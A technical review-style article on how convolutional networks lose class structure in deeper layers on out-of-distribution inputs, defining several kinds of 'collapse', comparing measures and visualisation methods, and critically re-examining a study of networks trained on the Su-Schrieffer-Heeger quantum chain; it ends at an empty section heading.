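# How Class Structure Is Lost in the Deeper Layers of Convolutional Networks on Out-of-Distribution Inputs

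## Layers, class clusters and how the loss of class structure is measured

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that classifies images, or other data laid out on a grid, by passing them through a stack of layers. After training on labelled examples, it often classifies new examples of the same kind almost perfectly. But its accuracy can fall close to random guessing when inputs come from a different distribution than the training data, for instance when photographs are noisier or blurrier, or when measurements come from a messier physical system. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD).

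One explanation for this failure is that the differences between classes disappear as inputs pass through the network. In some failing networks, the early layers represent changed inputs much like clean ones, while the later layers place changed inputs of every class close to clean inputs of a single class. Testing this explanation requires fixed terms and measurements, but the literature uses several of the terms in conflicting ways.

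### From input to label

A convolutional layer consists of filters, which are small grids of learned weights. Each filter moves over the whole input. At each position, the layer takes a patch $K$ wide and $K$ high across all $C_{in}$ channels (a colour image has three), multiplies its $C_{in}K^2$ numbers by the filter's weights and adds up the products. The sums from each filter form one new map. The network then applies a nonlinear function to the maps, usually the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Pooling then shrinks the maps by replacing each small block with its maximum or average.

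Waagen, Rainey and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models*, used a typical small network with two convolutional layers of 32 filters each, a pooling step, two more convolutional layers with 64 filters, another pooling step, a fully connected layer of 512 units, and ten outputs for ten classes. The networks that matter most for the depth account are even smaller. Cybiński, Płodzień and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing out-of-distribution generalization of neural networks*, trained them on a simulated quantum chain. Each network has three convolutional layers, then global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its mean, then a linear classifier.

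The vector of activations that an input $x$ produces at a given layer is its representation at that layer. The last layer before the classifier is the penultimate layer, and $h(x)$ stands for the representation there. The classifier holds a weight vector $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each class $c$, and the predicted label is

$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_c \; \langle w_c, h(x)\rangle + b_c .$$

The label depends only on which side of each of a few flat boundaries $h(x)$ falls, not on how far $h(x)$ is from the training data. Much of the confusion about "collapse" comes from forgetting this.

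A classifier normally loses some information about its input from layer to layer, because it has to discard whatever is irrelevant to the class. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, took nine networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and measured what fraction of the variance in a layer's input patches a decoder could reconstruct from that layer's output. In seven of the nine, counting only layers whose filters span more than one position, the decoder could reconstruct almost all of the variance at the first layer but only 10% to 40% at the last. The loss becomes a problem if the network also discards information relevant to the class when the inputs are changed.

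A class cluster is the region that clean inputs of one class occupy in a layer's representation space. Some layers may not have such clusters. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, estimated the density of the representations of ImageNet photographs in successive layers of ResNet152. The density had a single peak at layer 34 and two peaks at layer 97, one for animals and one for objects. Peaks for individual classes emerged only around layer 140. In a network like this one, changed inputs cannot move to the cluster of one class in the early layers, because those layers have no class clusters. An overlap of changed and clean inputs in an early layer is also weak evidence that the layer has kept the classes of the changed inputs distinct, since the clean classes overlap there too.

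### Generalisation and detection

OOD generalisation is the correct classification of changed inputs that still belong to the training classes. OOD detection is the recognition that an input is unfamiliar, whatever label the classifier gives it. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, write the two errors, in slightly different notation, as

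$$E_{gen} = 1 - \Pr\big(\hat y(x) = y\big), \qquad E_{det} = \Pr\big(S(x) \ge \lambda\big),$$

with both probabilities taken over OOD inputs. Here $S$ is a score of familiarity and $\lambda$ a threshold, which they set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. The first error needs true labels and the second does not.

Generalisation and detection work best with different representations. For generalisation, a blurred image of a cat should lie inside the cat cluster, but a detector using the same representation then cannot distinguish it from a clean image of a cat. Detection works best when the blurred image lies far from every cluster.

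Detection and generalisation research also usually use different inputs. Much detection research uses "semantic" OOD inputs, which belong to none of the training classes, whereas generalisation research uses "covariate-shifted" inputs, whose appearance changes but whose class stays the same. Harun and colleagues use "generalisation" differently, to mean how well a new classifier trained on the network's representations sorts classes that were absent from the original training. A network could do badly at that and still correctly label blurred versions of its own classes, so their results are only indirect evidence about the depth account.

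### Four meanings of "collapse"

Neural collapse is the best documented of the four. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks on seven image datasets and continued well after training error reached zero. Late in training, each class's representations in the penultimate layer converge to the class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$ between any two of $C$ classes, the widest equal separation possible. The classifier's weight vectors line up with the means, and the predicted label approaches that of the nearest class mean. Neural collapse therefore keeps the classes apart, but it describes training inputs, and its definition doesn't specify where the representation of a changed input will fall.

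In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) define feature collapse as a network mapping unfamiliar inputs into regions of representation space where familiar inputs lie. They trained networks on handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous, and then presented pictures of clothing. The density estimates for digits and clothing overlapped in two older designs, LeNet and VGG-16, but were better separated in a ResNet-18 trained with a limit on how far its layers could distort distances. The definition does not specify which cluster the unfamiliar inputs join, or whether they all join the same one.

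Single-class mapping is narrower and means that changed inputs from several true classes have representations at or near the cluster of one training class. According to the depth account, this happens in the later layers. Single-class prediction means that the classifier gives nearly all changed inputs the same label, wherever their representations lie.

Papers do not use these names consistently. Harun and colleagues use "feature collapse" for the shrinking of training classes onto their means, which is one part of neural collapse. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) distinguishes neural collapse from dimensional collapse, a fall in the number of independent directions that the representations use. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves, for an idealised training objective, that a network trained on data from a single domain keeps no information about the features that mark the domain. This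 loss of domain information would hurt out-of-distribution detection but could help generalisation, because inputs changed only in their domain features would have the same representations as their clean counterparts.

### An example with two classes

Suppose that the penultimate layer has just two coordinates, that the class means lie at $(4,0)$ and $(-4,0)$, and that the label depends only on the sign of the first coordinate, with positive values going to the first class. This is the geometry of neural collapse for two classes, with the means opposite each other and the boundary halfway between. Now let all changed inputs, whatever their true class, fall near $(1,9)$. Their distances from the two means are

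$$\sqrt{(1-4)^2 + 9^2} = \sqrt{90} \approx 9.5, \qquad \sqrt{(1+4)^2 + 9^2} = \sqrt{106} \approx 10.3 .$$

Every changed input gets the first label, so accuracy is one half if the two classes are equally common. A nearest-class-mean rule returns the same label as the classifier, because the first class mean is the nearer of the two. But the changed inputs lie farther from that mean than the distance of 8 between the two class means. There is no single-class mapping and no feature collapse, because no clean input lies near $(1,9)$ and a detector based on distance would reject all the changed inputs.

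Moving the changed inputs, widening the clean clusters or shifting the boundary gives other combinations. In the table, "spread" is the root-mean-square distance of clean inputs from their class mean. A spread of 0.1 with the boundary at zero counts as neural collapse.

| Clean spread | Boundary on first coordinate | Changed inputs of both classes | Neural collapse | Feature collapse | Single-class mapping | Single-class prediction |
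|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | near (1, 9) | yes | no | no | yes |
| 0.1 | 0 | near (4, 1) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 0.1 | 0 | half of each class in each cluster | yes | yes | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | near (4, 1) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.3 | 3 | scattered closely around (3, 0) | no | no | yes | no |

For any two of the four columns, some row has a "yes" in the first and a "no" in the second, so none of the four implies another. The second row depends on what counts as "near". The point $(4,1)$ is one unit from the first mean and about eight from the other, which looks like single-class mapping, but one unit is ten times the spread of the clean cluster, so there is no overlap.

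These properties are not fully independent. When changed inputs land well inside one cluster, they overlap with familiar inputs, and nearly all of them get that cluster's label unless the decision boundary cuts through it. But sharing a label does not necessarily mean that inputs fall in a single cluster, as the first row shows.

### Measures of class structure

To use the example for comparing measures, suppose the clean clusters have a spread of 1, and each changed input's representation is a clean one shrunk to a twentieth of its size, rotated by ninety degrees and shifted by $(1,9)$. Changed inputs of the first class then centre on $(1, 9.2)$ and those of the second on $(1, 8.8)$, each with a spread of 0.05. All changed inputs are still labelled as the first class.

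Distance to each class mean, scaled by within-class spread, tests for single-class mapping directly:

$$D_c(x) = \frac{\lVert h(x) - \mu_c \rVert}{s_c}, \qquad s_c = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n_c}\textstyle\sum_{i \in c} \lVert h(x_i) - \mu_c \rVert^2},$$

where $\mu_c$ is the mean of the $n_c$ clean inputs of class $c$. A typical member of the class scores about 1. Single-class mapping requires a small $D_c$ for the same $c$ across changed inputs of several true classes. In the example the scores are about 9.5 and 10.3, so the test fails for both clusters. For elongated clusters the Mahalanobis distance, which divides by the spread in each direction separately, is the better choice. Neural collapse causes a difficulty for both versions: as $s_c$ goes to zero, every input that is not exactly on the mean becomes infinitely far away. It helps to take $s_c$ from clean test inputs and to report the distances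 between the class means alongside.

The ratio of between-class to within-class variance asks whether the classes are still distinct, wherever they lie. With the covariance matrices of Papyan and colleagues,

$$R = \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W}, \qquad \Sigma_B = \operatorname{Ave}_c\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_W = \operatorname{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top,$$

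where $\mu_G$ is the overall mean, $h_{i,c}$ is the representation of the $i$-th input of class $c$, and the trace $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the variances along all coordinates. For changed inputs the means come from the changed inputs themselves, grouped by true class. The clean data in the example give $16/1 = 16$. The changed data give $0.04/0.0025$, which is also 16. By this measure the classes are exactly as distinct as before, although the classifier no longer separates them at all.

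Layers have different numbers of dimensions, which makes some comparisons between them awkward, so Waagen and colleagues use a statistic based on a graph. They pool the representations of two classes, join all the points with the shortest tree of straight lines, and count the lines $S$ that connect points of different classes. With $n$ and $m$ points in the two classes, the separation is $1 - S(n+m)/(2nm)$, which is close to 0 when the classes are mixed and close to 1 when they are well separated. In their illustration, $S = 11$ gives a separation of 0.08 and $S = 1$ gives 0.92.

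A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on one layer's frozen representations. Its accuracy at layer $\ell$ is

$$A_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_c\, (\langle v_c, h_\ell(x_i)\rangle + a_c) = y_i\big],$$

where $v_c$ and $a_c$ are the probe's own weights and constants, and the inputs $x_i$ played no part in fitting them. The choice of fitting data changes the question. A probe fitted on clean inputs and tested on changed ones measures whether the clean way of telling classes apart carries over. In the example it scores about one half, like the original classifier. A probe fitted on changed inputs and tested on other changed inputs measures whether the class information is still there, and it scores close to 100%, because the line at height 9 divides the two groups. A gap of this kind means that the network has kept the information and that its classifier makes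 no use of it. Only when the second probe also falls to chance have the classes merged, at least as far as a linear reading can tell. Spiridonov and colleagues, reviewing earlier probing work, add that accuracy reflects the capacity of the probe as well as the representation, which is one argument for keeping probes linear.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of representations of the same $m$ inputs through their pairwise similarities. In the linear version, $K_{ij}$ is the inner product of the representations of inputs $i$ and $j$ in one layer, and $L_{ij}$ is the same quantity in the other. The formula, as set out in *MIPIC* (2026), is

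$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}, \qquad \mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)}{(m-1)^2}, \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{m}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top .$$

Multiplying by $H$ subtracts the mean. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) interprets CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two centred matrices, which ranges from 0 to 1. Researchers can compute CKA between successive layers, first on clean inputs and then on changed ones, to find the depth at which the two sets of values start to differ. They can also compare clean and corrupted versions of the same images at one layer. They can't use CKA to compare two unrelated sets of inputs, because the rows of the matrices have to match.

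CKA can miss changes that stop a classifier from telling classes apart. Centring removes any shift common to all the representations, normalisation removes any uniform change of scale, and rotation leaves inner products unchanged. In the example, CKA between the clean and the changed representations is therefore exactly 1, even though the classifier gives every changed input the same label. Small samples are another weakness. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) finds that a popular CKA estimator is biased when inputs and features are few, and that the bias grows with the intrinsic dimension of the representation.

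Single-class prediction needs only the outputs. If $p_c$ is the share of changed inputs that receive label $c$, the entropy of the predicted-label histogram, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is

$$E = -\frac{1}{\log C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c .$$

The normalized entropy of the predicted labels is 0 when every input gets the same label and 1 when the labels are evenly spread. With two classes, a split of nine to one gives 0.47. A low value does not indicate a problem if most of the changed inputs really belong to one class, so the entropy of the true labels should be reported alongside it. Softmax entropy is a different quantity, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes for a single input. Mukhoti and colleagues found that softmax entropy for the same unfamiliar input could be low, high or anything in between, depending on which of several models trained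 on the same data was used.

### What PCA and UMAP preserve

Published evidence on where changed inputs land often consists of two-dimensional plots without any of these numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the representations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on, and projects the data onto the first few directions. This projection can shorten distances but not lengthen them, so any two points are at least as far apart in the layer as they are in a PCA plot. Points that look close together may still differ on components that the plot leaves out.

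The amount of variance a PCA plot leaves out differs widely between datasets. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) found that the first two components carried about 49% of the variance in two sets of single-cell measurements but only 5.8% in a set of human genotypes. In the genotype plot, one group overlapped with others that it separated from on the third component. Cybiński and colleagues treat distance in a PCA plot as representative of distance in the original space, which is reasonable when the plotted components carry most of the variance but doubtful otherwise.

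The result also depends on which data PCA is fitted to. Suppose the two-class example were in a layer with hundreds of coordinates, and the displacement of 9 units were along a coordinate that hardly varies among clean inputs. PCA fitted only to clean inputs would probably drop that coordinate, and the changed inputs would appear between the two clusters, somewhat nearer the first. Cybiński and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting PCA to all their test data at once.

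UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) builds a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points in the plane so that linked points attract one another and all points repel. It tends to keep neighbours together but does not preserve distances, and de Bodt and colleagues warn that the distance between clusters in such a plot does not indicate their distance in the original space. In their genotype data, a person with ancestry from two populations may appear inside one population's cluster, although a faithful map would put that person between the two. A changed input halfway between two classes could likewise appear inside one class's cluster.

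Points far from all others are also at risk, because every point has nearest neighbours, however distant. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that t-SNE, a close relative of UMAP, cannot show an extreme outlier as extreme in a finished plot, whatever the input. On a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, while PCA mostly kept them apart. The theorem covers only t-SNE, but in the paper's experiments with UMAP, strongly and weakly separated clusters produced much the same plot, which suggests that the two methods share a weakness.

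Where UMAP places the changed inputs near $(1,9)$ depends on how many there are. If there are fewer than the number of neighbours that UMAP looks for, their links have to reach into the clean data, and they reach the first class because it is slightly closer. The plot will tend to draw the changed inputs beside the first cluster, as if the network had mapped them there. If there are thousands, they link mainly to one another and form an island whose position relative to the clean clusters means little. Large distances in the plot can also be misleading. On standard sets of digit and clothing images, *EmbedOR* (2025) found that UMAP pulls some close neighbours drastically apart.

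De Bodt and colleagues conclude that a two-dimensional embedding can suggest a hypothesis but should not support a definitive statement about the data, and they advise testing the hypothesis independently. For single-class mapping, that means computing $D_c$ in the layer itself. The caution also applies to the spin-chain study, which compares layers using UMAP plots. In that study, Cybiński and colleagues note that UMAP is partly random and that the same raw data look slightly different in two of their figures.

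## Networks trained on an ordered quantum chain and tested on disordered ones

The most direct evidence for the depth account comes from Cybiński and colleagues, who trained small convolutional networks to distinguish two phases of a perfectly regular quantum chain, then tested them on chains with random irregularities. Huembeli, Dauphin and Wittek had already found that standard convolutional networks perform poorly on such tests, and had avoided the problem by using a different training method. Cybiński and colleagues wanted to know why the standard networks fail, and whether a user could predict the failure without labelled data from irregular chains. Their study appeared as a preprint in June 2024 and in the journal *Machine Learning: Science and Technology* in January 2025.

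The chain is a good test case because a known feature of the input, the edge state, identifies the phase in both ordered and moderately disordered chains. A network that relied on this feature should classify both kinds of chain correctly.

### The chain and its edge states

The Su-Schrieffer-Heeger (SSH) model describes a particle hopping along a row of sites that come in pairs, called cells. The particle hops between the two sites of a cell with amplitude $v$ and from one cell to the next with amplitude $w$, which Cybiński and colleagues fixed at 1. A state of the particle assigns an amplitude $a_n$ to the first site of each cell $n$ and an amplitude $b_n$ to the second. In an eigenstate, which is a state with a definite energy $E$, the amplitudes satisfy

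$$E\,a_n = v\,b_n + w\,b_{n-1}, \qquad E\,b_n = v\,a_n + w\,a_{n+1},$$

where amplitudes beyond the ends of the chain count as zero. The square of an amplitude gives the probability of finding the particle on that site.

When $v = 0$, no hopping connects the first site to the rest of the chain. A particle there has zero energy and can't leave, and the same goes for the last site. These two states are the edge states. They survive when $v$ is positive but smaller than $w$. For a long chain, setting $E = 0$ in the second equation gives

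$$v\,a_n + w\,a_{n+1} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a_{n+1} = -\frac{v}{w}\,a_n .$$

Each cell therefore holds $(v/w)^2$ times the probability of the cell before it, or a quarter of it when $v/w = 0.5$. When $v$ exceeds $w$, the amplitude grows away from the edge instead, so no state is confined there. Physicists call the phase with edge states topological and the phase without them trivial.

The winding number expresses the same distinction for a closed ring, which has no ends. Each wave number $k$ in the ring has a complex number $h(k) = v + w e^{ik}$. As $k$ runs from 0 to $2\pi$, $h(k)$ traces a circle of radius $w$ centred on $v$. The winding number is the number of times this path goes round the origin, which is one if $v < w$ and zero if $v > w$. It also equals the number of zero-energy states at each end of an open chain. The phase is robust because a whole number can't change gradually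 under a small disturbance.

To add disorder, Cybiński and colleagues made every hopping amplitude random. The preprint gives the amplitudes between cells as $t_n = w + 2W\omega_n$ and those within cells as $m_n = v + W\omega'_n$, with each $\omega$ drawn uniformly from $-0.5$ to $0.5$. At a disorder strength of $W/w = 0.15$, the hopping between cells varies from $0.85w$ to $1.15w$. At $W/w = 2$, it varies from $-w$ to $3w$, so the random part can be larger than the regular part $w$.

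A disordered chain also needs a label. Cybiński and colleagues treated each chain as a block that repeats for ever and computed the winding number of the infinite result. For three regular cells, the quantity whose path they follow works out as $v^3 + w^3e^{ik}$. The same algebra for an irregular chain replaces $v^3$ with the product of all the $m_n$ and $w^3$ with the product of all the $t_n$, apart from a possible sign. The label is therefore "topological" when

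$$\Big|\prod_n t_n\Big| > \Big|\prod_n m_n\Big| .$$

This is an approximation for a chain of finite length, in which the edge states disappear somewhat before $v$ reaches $w$.

### What the networks received

Each input is a matrix with one column per eigenstate, in order of energy, and one row per site. The plotted examples have about 50 of each. Each entry is the probability of finding the particle on that site in that eigenstate. The energies come in pairs of opposite sign, so the two edge states, which have zero energy, occupy the two middle columns. In the topological phase those columns are bright at the top and bottom and dark in between, so those few pixels are enough to identify the phase.

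Disorder makes them harder to pick out. Random hopping also confines many of the other eigenstates to short stretches of the chain (Anderson localisation), so bright spots appear all over the matrix.

The networks are tiny, with only thousands of parameters. The first of the three convolutional layers (Conv1) has 4×4-pixel filters, and the other two (Conv2 and Conv3) have 3×3-pixel filters. Training one network took about a minute on an ordinary graphics card.

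The training set contained 5,000 matrices from regular chains, half from each phase, with $v/w$ below 0.8 or above 1.2. Cybiński and colleagues left out values near the transition to see whether the networks would still place the boundary correctly. The test data from regular chains covered $v/w$ from 0 to 2. The disordered test data covered the same range, with disorder from 0 to 5, in 25 random realisations.

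### One hundred networks, five successes

The networks shared all their settings and differed only in their random starting weights. The preprint gives results for 100 networks trained on regular chains, and for another 100 whose training data included some slightly disordered chains. All of them reached about 100% accuracy on their training data, but they did very differently on disordered chains:

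| Training data and outcome | Networks | Clean test accuracy | OOD accuracy | Reported error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular chains only, generalised | 5 | 95.5 ± 1.5% | 84 ± 3% | 0.168 ± 0.025 |
| Regular chains only, failed | 95 | 97 ± 2% | 55 ± 8% | 0.46 ± 0.07 |
| Slight disorder added, generalised | 22 | 94.7 ± 1.9% | 86 ± 3% | 0.153 ± 0.031 |
| Slight disorder added, failed | 78 | 97 ± 2% | 61 ± 9% | 0.41 ± 0.10 |

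No one could have picked out the five successful networks from their results on clean chains. Their clean test accuracy is, if anything, slightly lower than that of the networks that failed. The successful networks tend to put the transition at $v/w$ of about 0.90 to 0.95 instead of 1, which lowers their accuracy by 2.5 to 5 percentage points when the test points are spread evenly from 0 to 2. Cybiński and colleagues suggest that these networks may be detecting the earlier disappearance of edge states in a finite chain, which the infinite-chain labels ignore. If so, some of the errors counted against them on clean chains come from the labels.

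The errors in the last column do not follow from the formula that the preprint prints for them. RMSE is the root of the mean squared difference between true and predicted winding numbers. Both numbers are 0 or 1, so a mistake contributes 1 and a correct answer contributes 0, and

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{1 - \text{accuracy}} .$$

Accuracies of 55% and 84% should give about 0.67 and 0.40, but the preprint reports 0.46 and 0.168 and does not explain the difference. All four reported values are within 0.02 of $1 - \text{accuracy}$, and their standard deviations are close to those of the accuracies, so the calculation most likely left out the square root.

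Averaging each prediction over the 25 realisations before taking the difference would also lower the error, because mistakes that vary between realisations partly cancel. But it would not help at points where a network is always wrong, and the result would have to equal $1 - \text{accuracy}$ four times by coincidence. This matters because Cybiński and colleagues used an RMSE of 0.2 as the cut-off between success and failure. As written, the formula equates that cut-off with an accuracy of 96%, higher than any they report on disordered data. Without the square root, the cut-off is 80%, which fits the table, so "generalised" here seems to mean classifying at least 80% of disordered chains correctly.

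Cybiński and colleagues used slightly disordered training data consisting of 1,000 matrices at $W/w = 0.01$ and 1,000 at 0.05, which they labelled as if the chains were regular. The rise from 5 successes to 22 is too large to attribute to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals for the two success rates (about 2% to 11% and about 14% to 31%) do not overlap. Still, more than three quarters of the networks failed, even though they had trained on a weaker form of the disorder in the test.

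Networks trained on ordered chains can still classify disordered ones correctly. Yin and Ong (2026), in *Machine Learning of Topological Insulator and Anderson Insulator*, trained ten networks on an ordered chain with an extra long-range hopping term, which allows winding numbers of 0, 1 and 2. Averaged over the ten networks and 50 disorder realisations, the predicted phase map stayed accurate up to a hopping disorder of about 3.0 on their scale. At a disorder of 0.1, the mean confidence was 0.997 and hardly varied between networks, so failures like the 95 above can't have been the majority, at least at weak disorder.

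Yin and Ong's networks differed from those of Cybiński and colleagues in two ways, either of which might explain their better result. The input was a correlation matrix built from the lower-energy half of the eigenstates, and the classifier received the full feature maps rather than their averages. When Yin and Ong instead added random energies to individual sites, one class dominated the predictions. That kind of disorder breaks the symmetry on which the winding number depends. It also separates the input matrices from clean ones in a PCA plot, before any layer has acted on them.

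### Which parts of the input the networks used

To find out what the networks relied on, Cybiński and colleagues used class activation mapping (CAM), which exploits the global average pooling before the classifier. Let $A_k(p)$ be the value of the last convolutional layer's $k$-th map at position $p$, and $P$ the number of positions. The score of class $c$ is then

$$z_c = b_c + \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\sum_k w_{ck}\,A_k(p),$$

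where $w_{ck}$ and $b_c$ are the classifier's weights and constant. The inner sum is the exact amount, up to the factor $1/P$, that position $p$ adds to the score. CAM sets negative amounts to zero and stretches the result back to the size of the input. As a check, Cybiński and colleagues trained a network on artificial matrices of faint noise, in which the only difference between the classes was bright pixels at the ends of the two middle columns. The map lit up at those pixels.

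On the real task, most networks gave little weight to the edge states. One typical unsuccessful network, with 50.3% OOD accuracy, relied mainly on eigenstates around one quarter and three quarters of the way through the spectrum. A successful network, with 90.1% accuracy, gave more weight to the bright ends of the middle columns. Cybiński and colleagues report that networks of the second kind were more likely to generalise, but they do not give the counts.

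There are exceptions both ways. One network gave the edge states prominent weight but scored only 52.3% on disordered chains, while another put no special weight on them and reached 91.7%. The coarseness of the maps may partly explain this. With these filters, each position in the last layer draws on a patch of the input at least eight pixels wide, so a highlight over the middle columns can't show whether the network used the two edge states or their neighbours. The maps also don't show what pattern the filters respond to at a given place, and disorder may destroy that pattern even if the place is right.

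The non-edge eigenstates also contain usable information. Cybiński and colleagues measured the overlap, or fidelity, between each eigenstate at $v = 0$ and the corresponding eigenstate at other values of $v/w$. In the ordered chain, the fidelity of many non-edge states changes with $v/w$, so it correlates with the phase. At $W/w = 0.15$, this correlation has largely disappeared for states towards the extremes of the spectrum, and only the fidelity of the edge states remains a good indicator of the phase. A network that had learned to combine the non-edge signals would therefore perform perfectly in training but fail as soon as the chain became disordered.

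That plausibly explains most of the 95 failures, but the fidelity plot describes the data, not the networks. The inputs contain only squared amplitudes, without signs, so a network couldn't compute these overlaps exactly. Cybiński and colleagues present fidelity as one example of a misleading feature. They do not establish which misleading features the networks learned, or why training favours many weak signals over one strong one.

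They also could not use CAM on the disordered chains, where the networks fail. Even at a disorder of 0.05 or less, the CAM maps became lopsided for symmetrical inputs and changed sharply between neighbouring values of $v$. Converting each input number into a row of on-off values, like the level in a thermometer, made the maps stable again. But none of 100 networks trained on such inputs generalised well, even when the training data included slightly disordered chains.

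### The penultimate layer

The activation maps were inconclusive for the two exceptions, the successful network that ignores edge states (91.7%) and the failing one that gives them weight (52.3%), so Cybiński and colleagues examined the representations of these two networks. Neither is typical of its group. The paper does not show the layers of a typical failing network, which ignores the edge states.

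The 91.7% figure can't be one of five values with a mean of 84 and a standard deviation of 3, because none of the five can lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. Even with the most generous rounding, the limit is 91.5%. The network may be one of the 22 successes that trained on slightly disordered chains, or the percentage in the caption may be the accuracy of predictions averaged over realisations. If the network is one of the 22, the two networks differ in training data as well as starting weights, and the difference in training data could explain some of the contrast between them.

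In the PCA plot of the successful network's pooled output, regular chains form two well-separated clusters, one for each phase. Chains with disorder of 0.15 and 0.5 fall on the same two clusters. At a disorder of about 2, the chains begin to move away from these clusters, topological chains sooner than trivial ones, and at large disorder they form a third cluster.

The failing network's plot differs even for clean chains, which do not form two clear clusters, and the topological ones are scattered in disconnected groups. At a disorder of 0.5, the disordered data are already separate from the clean data. As disorder grows, they move further away and form what the caption describes as a third cluster, only weakly connected to one of the clean clusters. The main text reports three or four clusters at strong disorder.

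A regular chain depends on a single number, $v/w$, so the representations of regular chains in any layer form a curve. Each class cluster is a stretch of that curve, and the transition region joins the two stretches. Cybiński and colleagues removed regular chains with $v/w$ between 0.9 and 1.1 from the PCA plots, which opens a gap between the classes regardless of the network. But they did so for both networks, so the contrast between the two plots is still valid.

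Cybiński and colleagues added a sentence to the abstract of the published version saying that some characteristics of the representation predict good OOD generalisation. By this they mean continuity, in that slightly disordered data should overlap with clean data and then separate gradually. Results from two networks can suggest this rule but can't establish it. A proper test would compute the overlap for all 100 networks and compare it with their accuracies.

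### Layer by layer

An appendix shows UMAP plots of every layer of the same two networks. The plots use one random realisation of each disorder strength and include the regular chains near the transition.

The first plot in the sequence shows the raw input matrices. Disordered chains of each phase overlap with regular chains of the same phase, and Cybiński and colleagues remark that this unsupervised plot separates disordered chains by phase better than most of their trained networks do. The inputs therefore still carry the phase, in a form that nearest neighbours reveal, so the failing networks go wrong somewhere after the input.

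After Conv1, the plots of the two networks look alike. After Conv2 and Conv3, disordered data overlap the clean data in both networks up to a disorder of 1. At a disorder of 2 and above, the failing network's data separate from the original clusters, and the two disordered classes merge near the clean topological chains. This network also labels strongly disordered chains as topological.

The pooled outputs of both networks look like a one-dimensional curve. In the failing network, it is unclear whether even the clean classes are separate. Any separation disappears as disorder increases, and the disordered data again merge and end up in the range of the topological class.

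The depth account is based on this pattern of similar plots in the early layers and convergence on one class in the later ones. The network has three convolutional layers, so "later" means from the second layer on, and the convergence appears only at strong disorder. This judgement is based on how the plots look. Cybiński and colleagues report no distances to class means, linear probes or measures of class separation for any layer, and another random realisation might have given a somewhat different arrangement.

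### Reconciling the two pictures

The UMAP and PCA plots of the failing network's pooled output seem inconsistent. In the UMAP plot, strongly disordered chains lie within the range of the topological class. In the PCA plot, they form a separate cluster weakly linked to one class.

The PCA plot is more trustworthy here. PCA never lengthens distances, so the gap in its plot must also exist in the layer, whereas UMAP can place a distant group right beside the nearest clean points. The transition chains, which are present only in the UMAP plot, could add to this effect by providing intermediate points between the disordered data and a clean class.

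Both plots are consistent with a layer in which strongly disordered chains of the two phases lie together, at some distance from most clean chains. Their nearest clean neighbours would be topological chains, and they would fall on the topological side of the classifier's boundary. This arrangement amounts to single-class prediction, as in the earlier example with all the changed inputs near $(1,9)$. It also suggests that the two disordered classes have merged, but the plots do not establish single-class mapping, and only a probe fitted to disordered data could confirm the merging.

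Pooling can't separate two inputs whose Conv3 maps are the same. If two inputs are a distance $\delta$ apart after pooling, their Conv3 maps are at least $\sqrt{P}\,\delta$ apart. The PCA plot shows that at a disorder of 0.5 the failing network's disordered chains are already separate from the clean ones after pooling, so they must also differ in Conv3, where the UMAP plot shows an overlap. The difference in Conv3 is probably small compared with the variation among clean chains in thousands of other coordinates, and the UMAP plot doesn't show it. An overlap in the plots of the earlier layers is therefore weak evidence that those layers represent disordered chains like clean ones. The change may begin earlier, or at weaker disorder, than the plots suggest.

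Cybiński and colleagues leave open why the strongly disordered data end up on the topological side. The filters may respond to bright spots on a dark background, which indicate edge states in regular chains. Anderson localisation scatters such spots over the whole matrix, and pooling discards their positions, so a chain with many localised states could produce a strong "topological" signal whatever its phase. This would be consistent with the network failing even though it gives weight to the edge states. A direct test would be to paste artificial bright spots into the matrices of regular trivial chains and see whether the network then labels them topological.

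The successful network shows that inputs can lie far from the clean clusters and still be classified correctly. Its strongly disordered chains, those with disorder of 2 or more, also form a separate third cluster, and they make up about 60% of the test range. To reach 91.7% overall, the network must have labelled at least 86% of them correctly, even if it made no mistakes at weaker disorder. If the failing network, at 52.3% overall, also made no mistakes at weaker disorder, it labelled only about a fifth of the strongly disordered chains correctly. How much we can infer about the representations from either figure depends on the true phases at strong disorder. If nearly all of those chains belong to one phase, a network that always gives the same answer will score either very well or very badly.

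## Whether assigning every input to one class is an error

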